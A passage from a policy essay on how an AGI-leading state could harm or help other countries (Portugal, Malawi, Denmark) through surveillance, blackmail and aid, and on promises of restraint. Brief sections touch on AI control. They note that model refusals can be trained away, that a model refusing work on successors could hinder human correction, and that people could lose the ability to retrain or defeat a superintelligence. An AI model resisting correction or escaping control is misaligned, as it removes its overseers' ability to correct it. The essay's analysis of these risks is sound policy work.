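A leading state can also affect people abroad by selling their government surveillance tools. The harm is then more direct, because the local government does most of the spying and can arrest people. Bullock and colleagues worry that AGI could strengthen surveillance so much that society could no longer restrain the state.

The best evidence that AI can suppress dissent comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched almost three million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 episodes of local unrest. Local police forces bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology worked, the study used weather, because people are more likely to protest when it is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than it did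 elsewhere. The technology was far short of AGI, but the police who used it also had cameras, local records and the power to arrest people.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) counted 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy the technology from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. Those that did also tended to have less fair elections afterwards, but this may be because governments that intend to repress their opponents buy more of it.

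*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Steven Feldstein, Carnegie Endowment, 2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it to 63 countries and American companies to 32. The count includes ordinary uses such as traffic cameras, so it doesn't measure how many governments abused the technology.

The seller may also spy on its buyers. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over several decades. The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages, as The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built in Ethiopia, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, but China denied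 it.

AGI would make such exports more attractive because one system could watch the cameras, read the messages and write the police reports. Even a poor country could then run surveillance on the scale of the Stasi's without hiring a large secret police force. CNAS recommends that the United States limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer alternatives compatible with democracy. But an American system might be just as open to American spying, so a buyer that wanted privacy from both countries would have to inspect the system and run it on computers it controlled.

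### Why foreigners have little legal protection

Most countries' laws protect their own people from surveillance much better than they protect foreigners. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen from an American search of his homes in Mexico. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let the government make American companies help it monitor foreigners outside the United States. A court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. According to government figures, the number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024.

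Section 702 lets the NSA target any foreigner likely to have information relevant to American foreign affairs, not only suspected terrorists. That could include a Portuguese official who works on AI taxes. When Congress debates renewing the law, it argues mainly about Americans whose messages the NSA collects because they wrote to a foreign target.

Europeans gained some protection from American surveillance in 2022, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring it to be necessary and proportionate. The order also created a court to review complaints sent through national authorities in approved countries, which included Portugal but not Malawi. Even people whose complaints succeed do not find out whether the United States was spying on them. A president can also withdraw the order without asking Congress.

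China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The law also says that intelligence agencies must respect people's lawful rights, and Chinese officials deny that it makes companies break other countries' laws. But a company ordered to help would have no independent court where it could challenge the order. For a foreigner, the main practical difference from the United States is that American companies can sometimes resist their government in public.

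The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example, though it helped foreigners much less than it may appear. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a public statement that February, Amodei argued that the government could legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

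Amodei's reasoning would apply just as well to records about Portuguese people, but his objection did not cover them. He said that Anthropic supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced during the dispute, also ruled out the intentional surveillance of Americans within the United States but did not give foreigners the same protection. So one of the most public disputes a company has had with its government over AI surveillance was not about surveillance abroad.

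International law does little to protect people from surveillance by foreign states. No treaty generally forbids espionage in peacetime. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, but the United States maintains that its duties under the treaty apply only on its own territory. A state can still choose to protect foreigners. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, and parliament had to rewrite the law. A country without AGI can't force the United States or China to adopt such a rule, but it could ask for one in return for buying their AI.

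### What AGI and a monopoly would add

States already spy on people in other countries without AGI. AGI would mainly improve this surveillance by making fewer mistakes, understanding hints and slang, and following thousands of people as attentively as a good analyst follows one.

Access to data limits surveillance more than the AI's intelligence does. If a message never leaves a Portuguese ministry's own network, even the best AI can't read it unless somebody breaks in, though an AI that is good at finding software flaws makes a break-in more likely. Countries differ greatly in how exposed their data is. China blocks many American services, and its people use Chinese assistants and messaging apps, so the United States can't obtain most of their data by ordering an American company to hand it over. Portugal relies heavily on American companies. In Malawi far fewer people are online, but those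 who are tend to use foreign services too.

A monopoly on AGI could remove much of this limit, because people would hand over the data themselves. If the only AGI ran on American computers, a Portuguese company that wanted to compete would have to share its plans and accounts with it, and a ministry would be tempted to share draft laws. An intelligence agency could then read them with just an order to the provider, without having to tap a cable or break a code.

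A second supplier would help less against surveillance than against a cut-off of AI. If China had AGI too, Portuguese firms could choose which foreign state was able to read their questions, but both might spy on them in other ways. A model that runs on computers in Portugal under Portuguese control would protect them. An open-weight model would do for many confidential tasks, but people would have to accept worse answers whenever the best model was much better, and officials short of time may well use the best model instead.

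## Would the leading state use its power against others?

A state that could blackmail, spy on or impoverish other countries might decide not to. Its good intentions would help them more against some of these harms than others.

Ordinary sales of AGI would be enough to cause unemployment in other countries, even if the leading state made no hostile decision. A generous government might even speed up the job losses by making sure everyone could buy AGI at a low price. In Portugal, for example, bookkeepers would lose their jobs sooner, but the country would keep more of the savings and could better afford to support them.

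Surveillance requires a state to decide to collect foreigners' data, as the United States and China both did long ago. Governments also spy on their friends, so a country can hardly expect to escape surveillance and can only hope that the leading state makes little use of what it learns.

To blackmail another country, a government has to choose a victim, make a demand and accept the consequences. Conquest requires an even more hostile decision. The debate about the leading state's intentions is therefore mostly about these two acts, although a country can lose access to the AI it uses without either, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

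### The case for a democratic leader

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that it matters enormously which state leads, because he expects superintelligence to bring military dominance. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey, so he would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt, and nobody at home could stop him from imposing his will abroad.

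Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he is unsure what the right values are, and free societies can notice and correct their mistakes. His case doesn't depend on Americans having better values. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept rules on safety and dangerous weapons. He models this on the American offer to help countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits on nuclear weapons.

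Amodei has expressed a similar hope for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who hold such views generally present a democratic lead as something to strive for, and don't predict with confidence that the democracies will win.

American history gives mixed support to the view that a democracy would not use its power against other states. When the United States was the only nuclear power, it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, and it gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan. But in 1953 and 1954 it helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran and Guatemala, after one had nationalised a British oil company and the other had taken land from an American fruit company. Both operations were secret, so American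 voters had no chance to object. Because foreigners cannot vote, elections protect them only from harms that the country's own voters know and care about.

Countries also differ in which leading state they have reason to prefer. Portugal, an American ally, has good reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese, but Iran, which American forces have bombed, may not.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Situational Awareness* assumes that the character of the state that wins the AGI race will protect everyone else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues instead that a country should not depend on another state's character for its survival. It assumes that AI automates its own research and that no international agreement stops dangerous development. Under those assumptions, it concludes that the race ends with one superpower permanently dominant, a war started by a superpower that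 was about to lose, or a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls.

A middle power that allies with one superpower and hopes it wins is making what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nobody could force it to. If Portugal gave the United States a 70 percent chance of getting there first and an 80 percent chance of meeting each later condition once it had met the earlier ones, the wager would have about a 36 percent chance of succeeding (0.7 × 0.8³).

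Portugal would still face most of this risk if it stayed neutral. A great-power war or runaway AI could harm it anyway, and it would be just as weak beside the winner. Joining an alliance mainly affects how the winner treats Portugal afterwards. The calculation therefore supports preventing the race more than it supports staying neutral.

The paper's strongest point is that the patron's goodwill would have to last. An ally that keeps some power of its own can survive one unfriendly government until the next takes office. Without that power, it depends on every future government behaving well. If an abusive government has a 2 percent chance of taking office each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is about 64 percent. Countries such as the Netherlands could use their supply-chain chokepoints to delay the outcome, but the paper predicts that superpowers would build their own supply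 chains in "a handful of years".

Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to get access to advanced American models and a place in the American data-centre network. The country seems to be a counterexample, but it made this bargain while the United States still wanted those assets. The bargain doesn't show how the country would fare if AGI made the United States so rich that it no longer needed foreign investors.

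The deeper disagreement is about whether any state will ever become that powerful. The RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no state could impose absolute dominance at any single moment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the possible results of the first AGI, because competitors might soon catch up. American leads have so far lasted months, which fits Mazarr's view better, although automated AI research could lengthen them. If no state gained a decisive strategic advantage, other countries would keep some means of resisting, and the Vassal's Wager would resemble an ordinary unequal alliance.

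### Making a promise that a powerful state would keep

A leading state could try to reassure others by binding itself in advance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. They want to make it less likely that a frightened rival attacks before the United States gains that ability.

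They identify two reasons to distrust such a promise. AGI might make the United States so powerful that today's penalties for breaking its word no longer mattered. Its intentions might also change, because new people take office or power changes those who have it.

Their model shows which penalties could help. Suppose an aggressive government would gain V by using its advantage against another country, and would suffer a penalty m only if it broke its promise. It keeps the promise if

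m ≥ V

If domination is worth $5 trillion to the leading state and the damage to its reputation costs $1 trillion, it will break a promise not to dominate others. Making an expensive gesture beforehand doesn't make the promise more credible. If the government has to pay m whatever it does later, it compares V − m with −m, where V is its gain from domination, so m doesn't affect its choice. An aggressive government would gladly pay for the gesture to look harmless until it was strong enough to dominate.

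China would not need to be certain that the United States would hold back in order to decide against war. It might, for example, see a 30 percent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 20 percent chance that it would then use it. Together these give a 3 percent chance of disaster. If a modest US promise halved the last figure, the chance of disaster would fall to 1.5 percent, which might be enough to make war look like the greater risk.

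### Diplomacy, model specifications and internal checks

Diplomacy is the easiest of the measures Patell and Guest propose. Regular meetings would give other governments some evidence of American goals and let them notice if those goals changed. But officials can give reassurances they don't mean, and a friendly official today may not be in charge when AGI arrives. Patell and Guest therefore see diplomacy mainly as a way to negotiate stronger commitments.

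The United States could also require AI companies to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. If training a model to follow its specification worked, the model would refuse if a general asked it to plan an attack on Denmark's power grid.

Other governments could read a published specification, but they would also have to check that the armed forces used a model that followed it. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that nobody had altered the model and that no secret data centre was running another one. The United States might not allow such inspections, because they could reveal how to build better AI.

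Even a model that perfectly followed a rule in its specification against helping with conquest might help by accident. It could invent a new material for medical implants that also made missiles harder to detect. It might also help build a successor that lacked the rule. To prevent this, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor without the rule, and such refusals could make it harder for people to correct an AI with dangerous goals.

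Internal checks constrain people rather than machines. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the government could set strict rules for using models that lack safeguards. Congress could require its consent before a first strike. Other countries could verify a new law more easily than a model's behaviour, because they could read the law and watch whether presidents obeyed it.

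The wording of any law requiring the president to consult Congress would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That wording might not cover an AI attack, which could involve no soldiers and last only hours. Presidents can also limit their reports on some covert operations to eight leaders of Congress.

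Patell and Guest discuss a more unusual way to create a material penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The penalty would apply only if the United States broke its promise, as their model requires. But the chips might be worth little compared with what the United States stood to gain from an attack, and it could try to capture the data centre at the same time.

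All these measures protect a country's survival, but they don't prevent many lesser harms. A government could keep its promise and still spy on Portugal or cut off its access to AI. The United States also has a strong reason to reassure China, because China could start a war, but much less reason to reassure Portugal. Portugal would benefit fully only if the promise covered every country.

### A superintelligence that refuses conquest

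In the second stage of Forethought's plan for middle powers, a superintelligence would refuse to help the United States attack those countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The AI might also have a duty to keep sharing new technology with them.

Inspecting how developers had trained the AI would not show whether a government could later retrain or defeat it. Forethought compares verifying whether one could to working out who would win a civil war. Forethought also expects people to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which they could not take it back. A government might therefore think it had bound its successors when it hadn't, or give up more control than it intended.

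A commitment that expired after two years would be easier to accept. It could cover the period of fastest progress, but other countries would need a different protection by the time it ended. Forethought also suggests that allies could now ask to see the specifications of models that the US government uses, and argue that powerful military AI should obey international law.

Somebody would also have to define interference. An AI could easily recognise an invasion, but a tariff, a spy satellite or a refusal to sell medicine is harder to judge. A narrow rule would allow most kinds of blackmail, while a rule against all pressure would forbid ordinary sanctions, and no American government is likely to accept that.

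### What could change a leader's intentions

An election can change American policy within months. This helps other countries if they can wait for a friendlier president, but it is dangerous if the United States has a decisive strategic advantage, because one hostile president could then do permanent harm. Even a friendly president could not guarantee how the next would behave.

A president might also use AI to stay in power. Rendall and colleagues argue, against Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could strengthen a would-be dictator inside the United States. Davidson discusses similar dangers to democracy in an interview by Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. If a dictator did take over, the United States would no longer be a democracy, which was Portugal's reason for trusting it. Forethought therefore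 thinks strong middle powers could benefit the United States too, since they would have an interest in keeping it democratic and keeping its AI companies competing with one another.

Commercial interest usually favours restraint. AI companies earn more if they can sell abroad, so they have reason to lobby against cutting off foreign customers. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* adds that AI may increase economic power in particular, which suits a foreign policy based on trade and diplomacy rather than force. But the US government overrode companies' commercial interest in June 2026, and companies have little reason to lobby for a country that buys almost nothing.

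Fear of a rival can lead even a well-meaning government to harm other countries. If American leaders believed that China was about to overtake them, they might demand a third country's minerals, ports or data centres to keep them from China. Mazarr suggests that both powers formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States avoid using new abilities in ways that imply it wants to subjugate others. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he also proposes better intelligence about rivals' progress and stronger defences, so that neither side has to rely on the other's word.

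### What a generous leader could give

Other countries might also benefit from an AGI that one state controls, and the case against a monopoly is incomplete without those benefits. Malawi has about one doctor for every 20,000 people. A good medical AI could help nurses there decide whom to send to hospital, though it could not operate on patients. The same system could advise farmers, teach children and draft contracts.

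Giving people in a poor country access to AI would cost the leading state very little. At $1 per million tokens, supplying each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people with a million tokens a month, equivalent to several long books, would cost about $260 million a year, roughly the price of three modern fighter aircraft. Phones, electricity and internet connections, which many Malawians lack, would cost extra.

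New medicines could spread even more widely, because a factory can copy a drug once somebody has discovered it. Patell and Guest point out that even America's adversaries would benefit if America used AI to eradicate diseases. The leading state would still have to permit cheap copies, and poor countries would need clinics to distribute them.

The gains in income could be even larger, but the estimates are speculative. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario". An economy growing at that rate would be about six times as large after ten years.

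Even with much slower growth, a country's starting date matters. Suppose AI could raise a poor country's growth from 4 to 10 percent a year. After 20 years, its economy would be 6.7 times as large if the faster growth began at once, but only 3.8 times as large if it began ten years late. The industrial revolution shows how long such delays can last. According to rough estimates, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali in 1800, and it is about 25 times as high today.

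### An ally that refuses to give up territory

Denmark has already had to refuse a demand for territory from an ally, the United States. Donald Trump proposed buying Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, during his first term, and in January 2025 he would not rule out military or economic pressure to get it. A year later he announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that would last until the United States could buy the island. He dropped the tariffs within a week and said he would not use force.

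The US demand for Greenland is hard to reconcile with the idea that a democratic leading state would protect other democracies. Denmark is a member of NATO and lost about as many soldiers in Afghanistan, relative to its population, as the United States did, but its loyalty did not prevent the demand. However, most Americans opposed taking Greenland by force, and a Chinese public would probably have found it harder to make its opposition felt in a similar case.

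Denmark could refuse because the European Union could retaliate and the United States had a lot to lose from a trade war. With AGI, an American president could threaten to cut off the AI on which Danish firms and hospitals relied, and the United States might need Europe's goods less. With a decisive strategic advantage, the president would hardly need to fear retaliation, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* would be right that Denmark had no recourse.

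A rule requiring American AI to respect other countries' sovereignty would help if the president ordered an invasion of Greenland. It might not help against an offer to buy the island backed by tariffs, because a purchase is formally voluntary. The dispute over Greenland also weakens Forethought's hope that the United States would give up little by binding itself, because Forethought assumes that controlling other nations isn't an important American goal.

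### A poor country with nothing the leader wants

Malawi has much less reason to fear blackmail if the leading state wants nothing from it. It is more likely to suffer from neglect. Segal doubts that middle powers can control their own AI, and thinks developing economies have even less chance. Malawi would therefore depend on AI that others sold cheaply, gave away or published.

The United States has been very generous to poor countries before. American officials credit PEPFAR, the programme against HIV that President George W. Bush started in 2003, with saving about 25 million lives, many of them in countries like Malawi. But after American voters elected a different president, his administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, even though Malawi had not refused any American demand. The administration soon exempted HIV treatment, but many clinics had already had to interrupt their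 work.

Aschenbrenner's plan to share the benefits of superintelligence would do little to prevent such a reversal. He wants to offer them to adversaries in return for cooperation, and Malawi has little to offer or withhold. Patell and Guest's proposed measures might keep the United States from attacking Malawi, but they would not oblige it to help. An AI with a built-in duty to share technology would be much more useful to Malawi, but Malawi would have to rely on stronger countries to negotiate for one.

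A second state with AGI might be the most practical source of help. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both gave aid to poor countries to win their support, and two states with AGI might compete in the same way. A state with a monopoly would have less reason to offer aid. Malawi would be safest with gifts that the giver can't take back, such as a published model or the formula for a medicine.
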